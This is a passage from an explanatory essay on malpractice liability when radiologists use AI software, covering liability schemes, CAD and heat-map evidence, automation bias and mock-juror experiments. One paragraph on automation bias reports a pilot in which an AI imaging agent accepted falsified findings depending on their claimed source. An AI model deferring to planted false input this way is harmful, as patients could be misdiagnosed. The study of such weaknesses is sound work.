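At first, the standard of care will require a doctor and a machine together, if the pair does better than either alone. But because paying for both is expensive, hospitals and insurers will give each remaining doctor more cases to check, until the checks become superficial. Once the machine alone does as well as the pair, they will drop the doctor. Fewer specialists will then train, fewer people will be able to notice the machine's mistakes, and new machines will learn from records full of old machines' diagnoses. The paper calls this a "diagnostic monoculture". It proposes to prevent it by making meaningful human participation part of the standard of care, and acknowledges that this would be costly.

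Their starting assumption looked more speculative in 2019 than it does now, and some of their evidence for it was poor. They cited figures for radiology in which AI found 92.4% of breast tumours and humans found 73.2%, but these came from microscope slides, and the AI made eight false alarms per image. MASAI is far better evidence. It meets their definition of superiority, with higher sensitivity and the same specificity, but for radiologists supported by AI, not for AI alone. AI alone has a weaker record. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* cites a large American study in which AI recalled more women than radiologists did at both thresholds tested.

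The history of CAD only partly supports the plausible claim that law will then compel adoption. CAD became close to universal without being better, largely because of payment. Law may have contributed, since 80% of the radiologists surveyed called CAD the standard of care, but it spread without a court judgment forcing anyone to use it. The greater danger may be that doctors will adopt whatever insurers pay for and courts will then treat it as the standard, rather than that courts will demand superior machines. A rule that defers to custom makes this worse, while a rule based on evidence of benefit would at least let a radiologist refuse a bad product.

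The prediction about human checking has partly come true, though for a different reason. In Sweden's MASAI trial, one radiologist read most of the mammograms that two would otherwise have read, and EDITH is testing whether England can do the same for some of its mammograms. Both countries have public health systems and too few radiologists, and malpractice suits have little to do with the change. Froomkin and colleagues did foresee that economics could reduce human checking without legal pressure. The saving is harder to make in the United States, where only one radiologist reads each mammogram, so removing a reader would leave none.

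Removing a reader did not make screening worse in MASAI, which counts against the fear that fewer human readings must mean poorer care. The trial does not answer the longer-term worry, because its radiologists trained without AI and two years is too short to show what happens to people who have always had it. Nor did it test the overloaded checker the authors describe, who reviews too many cases to do much more than catch absurdities. If hospitals use the 44% saving to give each radiologist more scans instead of more time, they will be testing that arrangement on patients. The radiologist would probably remain liable for every miss, which is why the authors compare that doctor to the "crumple zone" of a car.

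The monoculture seems least likely in cancer screening. A cancer that both the AI and the radiologist miss usually grows until a doctor finds it some other way. The Swedish researchers counted such cases to measure the AI's errors, and developers can use them to correct it. But when a small bleed or a subtle fracture is missed and heals on its own, no later diagnosis reveals the error. If the AI's reading goes into the record as the diagnosis and the next system trains on that record, the new system learns the mistake. Froomkin and colleagues note that databases linking images to what later happened to the patient are uncommon, and without them neither a hospital nor a court can easily tell whether the machine is still better than the doctors it replaced.

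## What does the law expect when the radiologist and the software disagree?

Even a radiologist who never made a mistake would regularly disagree with the software. In the example of 1,000 head CTs, the software wrongly flags about 48 scans and misses five bleeds, so that radiologist would overrule it about 53 times. Real radiologists also make mistakes, and one who disagrees with a flag can't be sure at the time whether the error is the software's or their own.

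### The eight cases of Price, Gerke and Cohen

Most legal writing on this problem starts from a scheme in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019). The scheme sorts cases into eight types by whether the software recommended the standard of care, whether its recommendation was right for the patient, and whether the doctor followed it.

A later version, in the *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law* (2024), involves a patient with chronic migraine. "Oldrug" is the standard treatment. "Newdrug" is a drug for cancer patients that may reduce migraine dramatically but can have severe side effects, so the profession discourages using it for this. The software recommends one of the two drugs, and the doctor prescribes one.

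| Case | Software recommends | Right for this patient? | Doctor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard care | Yes | Follows | No injury |
| 2 | Standard care | Yes | Rejects | Injury, liability |
| 3 | Standard care | No | Follows | Injury, no liability |
| 4 | Standard care | No | Rejects | No injury |
| 5 | Nonstandard care | Yes | Follows | No injury |
| 6 | Nonstandard care | Yes | Rejects | Injury, no liability |
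| 7 | Nonstandard care | No | Follows | Injury, liability |
| 8 | Nonstandard care | No | Rejects | No injury |

The doctor is liable only in cases 2 and 7, where the doctor prescribed Newdrug and it harmed the patient. The software's advice does not change the result, since the doctor ignored it in case 2 and followed it in case 7.

This gives doctors a poor incentive. Suppose the software's nonstandard advice is right with probability *q*. A doctor who follows it injures the patient with probability 1 − *q* and is liable for the injury, while a doctor who rejects it injures the patient with probability *q* and is never liable. If the software is right nine times in ten, always rejecting its nonstandard advice injures nine times as many patients as always following it, but it is the only policy with no legal risk.

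According to Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, Price and colleagues concluded that the "safest" use of medical AI is as a "confirmatory tool". They regretted this because software that outperforms doctors must sometimes disagree with them, and those disagreements are where it could improve care. Medical Economics (2025) reports that Sara Gerke was still giving the same advice six years later.

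A mathematical model by Tinglong Dai, who studies business analytics, and his colleagues suggests that liability may also distort doctors' use of AI. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns* reports that doctors in the model overuse AI when they expect it to agree with them. They are wary of it when they are uncertain, because a doctor who asks for advice and then departs from it may be easier to sue. Radiologists often can't choose whether to consult AI, because a flag can appear on the worklist or the image whether or not they want one.

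The scheme describes the law as it stood, and the *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law* expects cases 6 and 7 to change. Once a respectable minority of the profession follows the software, a doctor who also follows it and harms the patient (case 7) gains the protection that many states give to such minorities. Case 6 should change more slowly, because the same rule protects doctors who keep to the old practice until almost no one else does. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) found that rejecting nonstandard advice did not shield a doctor from blame by mock jurors, who may therefore already be ahead of the courts on case 6.

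### A flagged scan and an unflagged one

The scheme is harder to apply to a scan than to a drug. Doctors can look up the standard treatment for migraine before they prescribe, but no reference gives the standard reading of a particular head CT. In radiology, "standard care" has to mean the reading a competent radiologist would have given, and experts usually argue about what that reading would have been only after the patient has sued.

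Suppose the software correctly flagged the thin crescent of blood on the scan of the man who fell. The radiologist looked at the flag, but took the crescent for a scanner artefact and reported no bleeding. If a competent radiologist would have reported the crescent, this is case 2 and the radiologist is liable. If a competent radiologist would also have called the scan normal, it is case 6 and the man recovers no damages. Expert witnesses would have to settle the same question even if the hospital had never bought the software.

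But the flag does change the evidence. If the software put a coloured patch over the crescent, the radiologist can hardly claim not to have noticed the spot, so the defence has to rest on how they interpreted it, as it did in *Penney*, the English case on cervical smears. The radiologist can use that defence only if they had a reason for dismissing the flag.

Rejecting a flag is not careless in itself, because about half the flags in the example are wrong. A plaintiff's lawyer who tells the jury that "the computer saw it and the doctor ignored it" leaves out the flags the doctor was right to ignore.

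Now suppose the software did not flag the scan and the radiologist also missed the crescent. This is case 3 if a competent radiologist would have called the scan normal, and case 7 if not. The missing flag is no defence in case 7, especially if the product was triage software, which the FDA has warned cannot rule out disease.

A radiologist can also mistakenly report a bleed that the software did not flag. The patient might then undergo a needless scan or spend a needless night in hospital. He could recover damages only if a competent radiologist would not have reported a bleed and the mistake caused him real harm, and few such claims would be worth bringing.

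### Marks on cancers that radiologists would have passed over

Case 6, in which the software is right and a competent radiologist would still have called the image normal, does happen, at least with CAD. In 2004 Debra Ikeda and colleagues, including the radiologist and lawyer R. James Brenner, published a study of women whose cancer had appeared on a screening mammogram after an earlier one had been read as normal. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Ignoring breast CAD findings need not breach standard of care*, the researchers collected 493 such pairs of mammograms, taken on average 14.6 months apart, and gave the earlier ones to five radiologists who did not know the outcome. For 172 cancers, no more than two of the five would have recalled the woman for more tests, and the researchers ran the CAD system on those earlier films.

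| Radiologists who would have recalled the woman | Cancers | Share marked by CAD |
|---|---|---|
| None of five | 82 | 29% |
| One of five | 51 | 49% |
| Two of five | 39 | 59% |
| All subtle cases | 172 | 42% |

Computer-aided detection (CAD) marked about 72 of the 172 cancers. For about 24 of those (a third), none of the five radiologists would have recalled the woman. On average, each radiologist would have recalled about 20% of the marked cancers and 12% of the unmarked ones. So a correct mark is weak evidence that a competent radiologist would have acted on that spot.

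The figures also bear on the defence's argument in *Gray* that a careful radiologist might miss calcifications that CAD left unmarked. CAD and the radiologists did tend to miss the same cancers, but the link was weak, since CAD also left unmarked 41% of the cancers that two of the five radiologists would have recalled.

Brenner concluded that a CAD mark should not change the standard of care for recalling a woman. He told Diagnostic Imaging that a radiologist who did not recall a woman with a truly suspicious lesion would have to give a rationale, with or without a mark. "The legal test for the law of negligence is not accuracy, but reasonableness," he said.

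That is a correct statement of the law, but the study supports it only in part. The five radiologists read the films without the marks, so their readings are good evidence of what competent radiologists do unaided. But a jury in such a case must decide what a competent radiologist would do after the software has marked the spot, and some of the five might have changed their minds on a second look. Brenner's co-authors also included employees of the CAD maker R2 Technology, which had an interest in assuring customers that they could safely ignore the marks.

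### Can an explanation protect the radiologist?

Radiologists would find it easier to accept or reject a software flag if they knew what had prompted it. In *Machine Vision, Medical AI, and Malpractice*, Harned, Lungren and Rajpurkar (2019) acknowledge that doctors worry about trusting a "black box" and about being sued, but note that newer techniques make the results easier to interpret. They see this, together with the capabilities of machine vision, as an opportunity to argue that the technology "actually minimizes physician liability".

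With such a technique, the software in the example might display a heat map next to its flag, a coloured layer showing which parts of the image most influenced its result. If the colour lies over the crescent, the radiologist looks there again and either reports blood or notes why it is an artefact. If the colour lies over the scanner's headrest, the radiologist can dismiss the flag with a good reason. Either way, a jury would hear that the radiologist had checked the software's result. This depends on the map accurately showing what the software responded to.

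One widely used method, Grad-CAM, works inside the neural network. Partway through its calculations the network holds a set of coarse grids, each recording how strongly some learned pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM measures how much the score for a disease would rise if the values in a grid rose slightly, and uses the average as that grid's weight. It then adds the weighted grids together and discards negative totals:

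heat at a point = max(0, *w*₁*A*₁ + *w*₂*A*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*A*ₙ),

where *A*ₖ is the value of grid *k* at that point and *w*ₖ is its weight. Finally, the software stretches the result over the scan. The grids have far fewer cells than the image has pixels, so the map is always somewhat blurred. It also shows only a location, which can be right even if the network responded to something irrelevant there.

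Lungren and Rajpurkar later helped to test such maps in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, October 2022). The study compared seven methods with radiologists at locating ten common conditions on chest X-rays. One measure was the area shared by the map and the true outline of the disease, divided by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no overlap. All seven methods did worse than the radiologists, and Ridley, in *Solving the 'black box'*, gives the shortfall in average overlap as 24%. The researchers concluded that the maps were "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions".

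A malpractice case is about an individual clinical decision, and two further results in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* make matters worse for the radiologist. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind the radiologists on small findings and those with complicated shapes, which people tend to miss and argue about. It also located disease better when the network was more confident, so its maps were least dependable on images the network was unsure about, where a radiologist would most want an explanation.

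This doesn't refute the 2019 article, which claimed only that there was an opportunity to argue and didn't rely solely on explanations, but it does remove much of the support that heat maps could give. A radiologist who dismissed a correct flag because the heat map highlighted the wrong place would have relied on a method whose testers advise against this use. A plaintiff could make the opposite mistake by showing the jury a bright patch over the tumour as though it proved that the software had recognised cancer.

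Newer explanations combine pictures with words. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, asked 33 physicians to rate several kinds of explanation. The physicians preferred a box around the abnormality together with a written report, which they found easiest to understand and quickest to use. Some of the diagnoses were false, and 50% of the participants trusted them across all the methods tested. With so few participants, the true figure could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds. The result doesn't show that the explanations caused the trust, but it does show that physicians can accept a wrong diagnosis even when given explanations they like. A fluent paragraph is probably more persuasive to them than a blurred patch of colour.

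Radiologists surveyed for *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) asked for heat maps along with scores and written reasoning tied to features they use in practice. Senior radiologists were especially concerned about bias in the training data. A heat map of one patient's scan can't show that the training data included very few similar patients.

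### Automation bias

The law expects the radiologist to read the scan as carefully as they would without the software, but experiments suggest that this is hard. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own judgment, can lead a radiologist to report something because the software flagged it, or overlook something because the software did not.

A 2006 CAD study by Stephen Taplin and colleagues measured the second effect. Nineteen radiologists read 341 old mammograms twice, with and without CAD, in test sessions six months apart. About two thirds of the women had developed breast cancer within two years. Overall, CAD made little difference. Of the cancers that appeared within a year, the radiologists found 63.2% without CAD and 62% with it. But according to Patient Care's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer*, the result depended on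 whether CAD had marked the cancer.

| Cancers appearing within a year | Found without CAD | Found with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Marked by CAD | 82.7% | 83.1% |
| Not marked by CAD | 37.4% | 30.1% |

The marks hardly helped, because the radiologists already found most of the cancers that CAD marked. But when CAD left a cancer unmarked, they missed about one in five of the cancers they would have found without it (7.3 ÷ 37.4). Taplin thought they might have trusted the software over their own reading. The size of the effect in practice is uncertain, because the test sessions were unlike ordinary screening, in which perhaps one woman in 200 has cancer. The effect could well be larger there, because nearly all unmarked films show no cancer and readers learn to expect that.

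A later experiment by Dratsch and colleagues showed how much wrong advice can sway a radiologist. They gave 27 radiologists 40 mammograms with suggested scores on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast images. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from AI, and 12 of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises the results. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct score 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so experience helped a good deal but did not prevent the drop. The gap somewhat overstates the harm, because the higher figures include the benefit of correct advice and don't show how the radiologists would have scored alone.

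People may defer to advice whether or not it comes from a machine. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice made the doctors less accurate whichever label it carried. Software can have the same weakness. The 2026 paper reports a pilot that presented falsified findings to an AI agent that reads medical images, and whether the agent accepted them depended on their supposed source. The pilot's design was less clean than Gaube's, but its results give some reason to doubt that a hospital can cure automation bias by having a second AI system check the first.

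Automation bias complicates the standard of care. The American standard is what a competent radiologist would have done in the same circumstances, which now include the software. Taken literally, this would lower the standard for any cancer the software left unmarked, because competent readers find fewer of those with CAD than without it. A lawyer organising a blinded review of the scan must therefore decide whether to show the reviewers the software's output. Withholding it puts the reviewers in a different position from the defendant, but showing it lets the software's mistake excuse the radiologist's. A court would probably treat automation bias like fatigue or distraction, as a known hazard that a careful professional has to guard against. The sensible course is to run the review both ways and give the jury both results.

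### Declining to defer to a better machine

Most of this research concerns software that is no better than the radiologist. If the software is known to make fewer mistakes, it is less obvious that the radiologist should be free to overrule it. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues from English law that a doctor is not automatically negligent for declining to defer to a statistically better machine.

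One of Berz's reasons is that the doctor can't judge how likely the machine is to be wrong about a particular patient. Its published accuracy was measured on other people's scans, and the doctor rarely knows whether those people resembled the patient. Regulatory clearance gives less assurance than it does for a drug. A good average can also hide poor results in a group that was scarce in the training data, so a general duty to defer would benefit most patients but harm a few.

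Another reason is that "better" means better than the average doctor. A machine that beats the average may not beat a particular radiologist, who might be a specialist with thirty years' experience. Berz contends that to show negligence, a patient would have to prove that the machine's superiority was decisive for the specific case, patient and doctor, which is rarely possible.

Berz does accept that a duty to follow the machine can arise, on three conditions:

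1. The use is lawful and suits the patient, which means that the product has regulatory approval and the doctor uses it within its intended scope.
2. A body such as England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has endorsed it, or competent doctors have generally come to rely on it.
3. The doctor can understand, in clinical terms, why it produced this result.

When all three hold, a doctor may still depart from the machine's advice but must be able to give a reasoned explanation. A doctor who relies on an endorsed product will usually have acted reasonably, unless its result contradicts other clinical signs or the patient belongs to a group for which nobody has tested it. Berz gives the example of a clinician who stops investigating because a tool did not flag a brain tumour. The endorsement might protect that clinician, but it would protect a radiologist less, because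 a radiologist's job is to read the image.

The best reply to Berz is that the article relies on cases about causation, when negligence law needs statistics here to decide breach. Berz draws on *XYZ Ltd v Schering Health Care Ltd* (2002), an English case about whether the contraceptive pill had caused particular women's illnesses, and on judges' reluctance to infer what happened to one person from the rates in a population. Causation is about what actually happened. To decide breach, a court asks what a reasonable doctor would have done before anyone knew the outcome, when only probabilities were available. Doctors act on population figures whenever they prescribe a drug or order a blood test, and so does a radiologist who calls a shadow "probably benign".

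On this view a reasonable radiologist should let a flag change his or her opinion, by an amount that one can calculate:

odds of disease after a flag = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity).

If the software has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, a flag multiplies the odds that the crescent is blood by 18. A radiologist who thought the chance was 5% should now put it at about 49%. With a specificity of only 60%, the flag multiplies the odds by 2.25, and the chance rises to about 11%. Brenner's view that a mark should change nothing was therefore much easier to defend for CAD than it would be for a good modern product. This calculation assumes that the software's errors are unrelated to the radiologist's reasons for doubt. If the crescent is a kind of artefact that the software often misreads as blood, the flag is much weaker evidence, and a radiologist who knows this has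 an excellent reason to reject it.

Berz's other arguments can be challenged too. The standard of care is objective, so radiologists can't lower it by pointing to their own weaknesses. A radiologist who claims to be better than the machine might fairly be asked for evidence. The demand for an explanation is stricter than anything the law requires of human readers, who often can't say why they noticed one shadow and overlooked another. Given how badly heat maps did in 2022, that demand might also mean that no duty ever arises, or that hospitals meet it with explanations that only look convincing. Some of Berz's evidence that AI fails in practice comes from models that predict a patient's decline from medical records, which are a poor guide to software that reads scans.

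These objections do not establish a duty to follow the software. The sensitivity and specificity in the formula are themselves averages, and they may be wrong for a child, a patient with metal clips in the skull or a different make of scanner. Berz is right that the law should not punish a radiologist merely for disagreeing with a good average. But a radiologist who disagrees with a flag can look at the spot again, compare it with an older scan or ask a colleague before deciding whether to follow it. Because these steps take only minutes and a missed bleed can be fatal, omitting them is negligent under Learned Hand's formula even if the flag is probably wrong.

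Berz's framework allows for a duty to look again, since a reasonable clinician "may be expected at least to engage with" a validated system's advice. The remaining disagreement is about whether this modest duty should depend on official endorsement and an explanation of the flag. It probably should not, because a coloured patch shows the radiologist where to look, and looking again doesn't require knowing how the network works. Berz's three conditions make good sense for the much larger step of overriding one's own settled judgment because the software's reading differs.

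Berz considers several procedures for a disagreement that remains after a second look. A hospital could send the case to another physician, which adds a fresh judgment but takes time, or combine that with further analysis by software. It could also tell the patient about the disagreement, though few patients can judge which reading to believe. In urgent or high-risk cases, review by a second person could be automatic. For a head CT at three in the morning, that would mean waking someone up. A department could hardly do that for each of 48 false flags, but it might for the few that leave the radiologist unsure.

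### Extra tests and written reasons

A radiologist who doubts a flag has the easier option of writing "haemorrhage cannot be excluded" and recommending another scan. This protects the radiologist but burdens the patient. If the scan finds nothing, the patient has lost some time and money and is unlikely to sue. But if the radiologist dismisses the flag and is wrong, the patient may be left disabled, and the flag is on file. Even a patient injured by a needless biopsy would have a weak claim, because the flag makes ordering the biopsy look reasonable.

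A British general practitioner surveyed for *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine* feared being sued for "not doing a million tests that ChatGPT suggested", and another thought that lawyers' use of AI output against doctors would encourage defensive medicine. According to Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?*, a 2025 brief in JAMA Health Forum describes physicians as in a "no-win" position because others expect them to rely on opaque tools while they remain fully accountable for the outcome. These fears and predictions don't show how many extra tests AI has caused, and the Swedish MASAI trial found no clear rise in recalls.

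Some extra tests are worth doing. Suppose a careful radiologist would wrongly dismiss two of the 45 correct flags in the example and rightly dismiss all 48 false ones. Repeating the scan for all 50 dismissed flags would find two bleeds, or one for every 25 scans. Many people would accept that ratio for a possible brain bleed, but it would be much harder to defend if the next test were a needle biopsy of the lung. If only 10 in 1,000 scans showed a bleed, there would be nine correct flags and about 50 false ones, so finding each missed bleed would take far more repeat scans. The law could help by treating a reasoned decision not to test as seriously as a decision to test, but a radiologist can't rely on that without evidence of the reasons.

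The most useful evidence is a note the radiologist wrote at the time, such as "AI flag over left frontal region reviewed. Thin bright line continues across the bone edge on adjacent slices and matches the 2024 scan. Artefact, no haemorrhage." Such a note shows that the radiologist saw the spot and had a medical reason for the reading, uninfluenced by hindsight. Careful wording in the original report also helped the radiologist in *Brady*, the English case about a mass in the abdomen.

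A note can also hurt the radiologist, because if the line did not continue across the bone, the note proves that the radiologist looked at a bleed and gave a bad reason for dismissing it. But a missing explanation is probably worse. Sue Boisvert of The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer, predicted to MDedge that the first AI claim would involve a provider who departed from the software's advice and did not document why. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an opinion article by Sokol from September 2026 reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims in which AI may have been a factor. Sokol advises clinicians to have a reason for accepting or rejecting the software's recommendation, beyond the fact that the software made it, and to write that reason down. Clinicians who agree with the software also need a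 reason of their own, since "the AI flagged it" is a poor reason for an operation.

English courts may also hold a gap in the records against the party that should have kept them. Berz contrasts two cases. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co* (2010), an employer had failed to take legally required noise measurements, so the court viewed a deafened worker's evidence more favourably. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), the court refused to draw such an inference from a missing call log because nobody had a duty to keep it. The treatment of missing software output may therefore depend on whether anyone had a duty to record it. The European Union's AI Act imposes a record-keeping duty for high-risk systems, a category that covers many medical products, but it requires organisations to keep the automatic logs for only six months. Diane Gray sued about three years after her mammogram,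 and a hospital that deletes its logs after six months may have complied with the Act but have no logs to show a court in a case like hers.

Writing reasons takes little time if radiologists do it only for flags they reject. At half a minute each, the 48 false flags would take 24 minutes per 1,000 scans. But departments might automate the note as well. Adding a sentence such as "AI output reviewed" to every report would not show that anyone had looked at anything, and a plaintiff's lawyer could demonstrate this by producing a hundred reports containing the same sentence.

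When the software flags nothing and the radiologist calls the scan normal, there is no disagreement to explain, and no one can write down a reason for overlooking something. The radiologist may well have searched the whole scan carefully, or may have relaxed because no flag appeared, and the signed report will look the same either way. An opinion that the radiologist saved before seeing the software's result would be better evidence.

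## How do mock jurors judge a radiologist who used AI?

Recording an opinion before seeing the software's result helps a radiologist in court only if jurors give that record weight, and no reported verdict shows whether they do. Researchers have therefore asked members of the public to decide invented malpractice cases. This lets them change one fact, such as whether the software flagged the scan, and keep the rest of the case the same.

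### A missed bleed and a missed cancer

Michael Bernstein, an experimental psychologist at Brown University, and his colleagues published an experiment with mock jurors in NEJM AI in May 2025. His co-authors included Michael Bruno, a radiologist who studies reading errors, and Brian Sheppard, a law professor. According to 2 Minute Medicine, the 1,334 participants were adults living in the United States whose primary language was English.

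Of the 1,334 mock jurors, 652 read about a radiologist who missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The other 682 read about a radiologist who missed a cancer in a patient's chest, which delayed treatment and led to the patient's death (Garris, 2025, *Fault Lines*). The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the case and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. Those who answered no sided with the plaintiff. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the plaintiff in each version.

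| Version of the case | Missed bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, plus its false omission rate (1%) | 34% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, plus its false discovery rate (50%) | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI had flagged the finding and the radiologist rejected the flag, the share of mock jurors who sided against the radiologist was 16.6 percentage points higher than with no AI in the bleed case and 13.5 points higher in the cancer case. When the AI had missed the finding too, the share was 6.3 points lower than with no AI in the bleed case and 1.7 points lower in the cancer case, but differences of that size could be due to chance.

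Both results are roughly consistent with the law. A missing flag is no defence if a competent radiologist would have seen the bleed anyway. A correct flag gives the radiologist a second chance to see the bleed, so some extra blame for rejecting the flag is fair. Nobody can say whether 16.6 points is too much, because the bleed was invented and there is no way to establish how many competent radiologists would have caught it.

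### Why the error rates mattered

In the bleed case, telling participants that half of the AI's flags were wrong lowered the share who sided against the radiologist for rejecting a correct flag from 72.9% to 48.8%. That was slightly below the share with no AI, though that difference could be chance. In the cancer case, the same information lowered the share only from 78.7% to 73.1%. If the five groups were about equal in size, each had about 136 people, and a 5.6-point difference between groups of that size could easily be chance. The researchers suggested that participants may have thought the two diseases and their outcomes differed in severity.

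There is a good reason to tell jurors the software's false discovery rate, which is the share of its flags that are wrong. A radiologist who correctly dismisses a false flag injures nobody, so that dismissal never reaches a court. Jurors see only the disagreements in which the software turned out to be right, and may conclude that it usually is. If they know the rate is 50%, they can see that a radiologist would have been right to reject half of the flags.

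The false omission rate is more troublesome. When participants heard that only 1% of the scans the AI left unflagged showed disease, 34% found against a radiologist who had also missed the bleed, down from 50%. But if one scan in 100 showed a bleed, flagging scans by coin flip could produce the same figure, as with the "greater than a 99% chance" in *Gray*. A defence lawyer could therefore cut findings against a radiologist by 16 percentage points with a true statistic that doesn't measure how good the software is.

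The researchers think both effects occur because reminding people that the AI is imperfect makes them more forgiving of a radiologist's perceptual errors. Bernstein told Garris that people tend to think "AI is magic and gets everything perfect". This explanation fits the effect of the false discovery rate well, but it fits the effect of the false omission rate less well, since software that is wrong once in 100 unflagged scans sounds nearly perfect. Participants may instead have reasoned that a bleed must have been very hard to see if such reliable software missed it. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving some participants a false omission rate of 20%. They should be even more lenient if the software's imperfection explains the effect, and harsher if the apparent difficulty of the scan does.

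The experiment also gave participants only the figures that help the defence. If the judge admits such evidence, a plaintiff's expert could respond that the software correctly leaves 95% of healthy scans unflagged. In the example of 1,000 head CTs, this is true even though half of the software's flags are wrong. Jurors who heard both figures might not know how to weigh either, and the 24-point drop in the bleed case is probably the largest a defendant could expect.

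### One reading or two

Bernstein's group then tested whether the radiologist's own procedure makes a difference. The study appeared in Nature Health in March 2026. Its preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, describes a scenario in which a 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with acute neurological symptoms and has a brain CT to check for bleeding. The AI correctly flags the scan, but the radiologist reports no bleeding. The patient then receives t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and makes bleeding worse, and suffers irreversible brain damage.

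All 282 participants read this story, which had two versions that differed only in how the radiologist used the AI. In the single-read version, the radiologist interpreted the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the double-read version, the radiologist interpreted it first without the AI and then again with the AI's result, and found no bleeding either time.

After a single read, 106 of 142 participants (about 75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) after a double read, a difference of 21.8 percentage points. With groups of this size, the true difference could be anywhere from about 11 to 33 points. Participants were 41% more likely to find against the radiologist after a single read (74.7 ÷ 52.9 = 1.41), which Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* rounds up to "almost 50%". One sentence in AJMC's *AI Double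 Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reverses the direction of the effect, but the percentages later in the article are correct.

The 75% is close to the 72.9% from the first experiment, in which the radiologist also rejected a correct flag. The 53% is close to the 56.3% for a radiologist without AI. The comparison is loose because the participants were different, but a double read seems to remove the penalty for rejecting the flag and to give little further protection.

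The reason is less clear. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may reward a deliberate process, and that a single read may look like passive deference to the machine. The second explanation can't be right, because the radiologist in the single-read version overruled the machine. Participants more likely thought that a radiologist who looked only once had dismissed the flag without much thought.

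The two versions also differ in more than the number of readings, because the double reader formed an opinion before the AI could influence it. The preprint acknowledges that this early opinion might be enough by itself. A third version, in which the radiologist saw the flag first and then looked twice, would help to settle this. The answer matters to departments because recording an opinion before the AI's result appears may add almost no work, while a full second reading takes a radiologist's time.

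A plaintiff's lawyer could also use the double read to argue that this radiologist missed the bleed twice, the second time with a warning on the screen. That is a fair point under the objective standard of care, because if a competent radiologist would have reported the bleed, a second failed look does not make the report competent. According to AJMC, the researchers had told participants that radiologists must use the "care, skill, and knowledge ordinarily used by radiologists" in such circumstances. The double read is evidence of care but hardly of skill, and many participants seem to have given credit for effort. The New York judges in *Burns* had much the same worry, that jurors would excuse a doctor who had tried hard but still fallen below the standard.

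### Does a double read help the patient?

The second reading did not help the patient in the invented case, so any benefit has to come from other cases, especially those in which the AI is wrong. In AJMC's interview *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein says his group's work has shown AI mistakes leading radiologists into errors they did not make without AI. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports an experiment on drug treatment in which an incorrect AI classification of patients swayed most of the participating physicians, regardless of how reliable they thought AI was. Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's result should give a radiologist some protection against this influence.

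But double reading may also introduce a different bias. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that clinicians may examine an AI output less thoroughly when it agrees with what they already suspect. A radiologist who has just decided that a scan is normal may take the absence of a flag as confirmation and stop looking. If the AI does flag something, the radiologist has an opinion to defend and may find it harder to recognise blood in an area already dismissed as an artefact. Bernstein's group expects double reading to improve accuracy on balance, but offers this as theory.

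The mammography evidence does not show either whether reading first and then consulting the AI is better than a single reading with the AI's marks already visible, because Ulissey and his colleague compared their second look only with their own unaided first readings. To find out, Bernstein says, researchers need to have radiologists interpret the same set of scans under each arrangement, which is slow and expensive.

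The extra time depends on what counts as a second reading. Ulissey's second look added about 15 seconds per mammogram because he went back only to the marked places. If a head CT takes five minutes to read (an invented figure), reading 1,000 of them a second time in full would add about 83 hours. Reading every scan once without the AI, then spending one more minute on each of the 93 that the software in the earlier example flags, would add about an hour and a half. Most departments would have time only for the second arrangement, which offers most of the protection against automation bias. However, the participants in the experiment judged a radiologist who had interpreted the whole scan twice, and they might view a one-minute check less favorably.

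Triage software makes even this difficult, because the radiologist learns of the flag from an alert or the scan's move up the worklist before opening the images. A department could hide the reason for the move, and the radiologist might not guess it for a stroke patient whose scan was already urgent. But when an outpatient scan suddenly appears at the top of the list, its position reveals that the software flagged it.

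### Chemotherapy doses and a filmed trial

Evidence from outside radiology also supports the finding that people blame doctors more for rejecting correct AI advice. In March 2020, Tobia and colleagues gave American adults a case, adapted from Price and colleagues, about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or a nonstandard dose five times as large. The physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment always harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision, with higher ratings meaning less liability. The researchers excluded about a third of those who finished, mostly for failing comprehension checks, and analysed the ratings of the remaining 1,356. Including everyone did not change the result.

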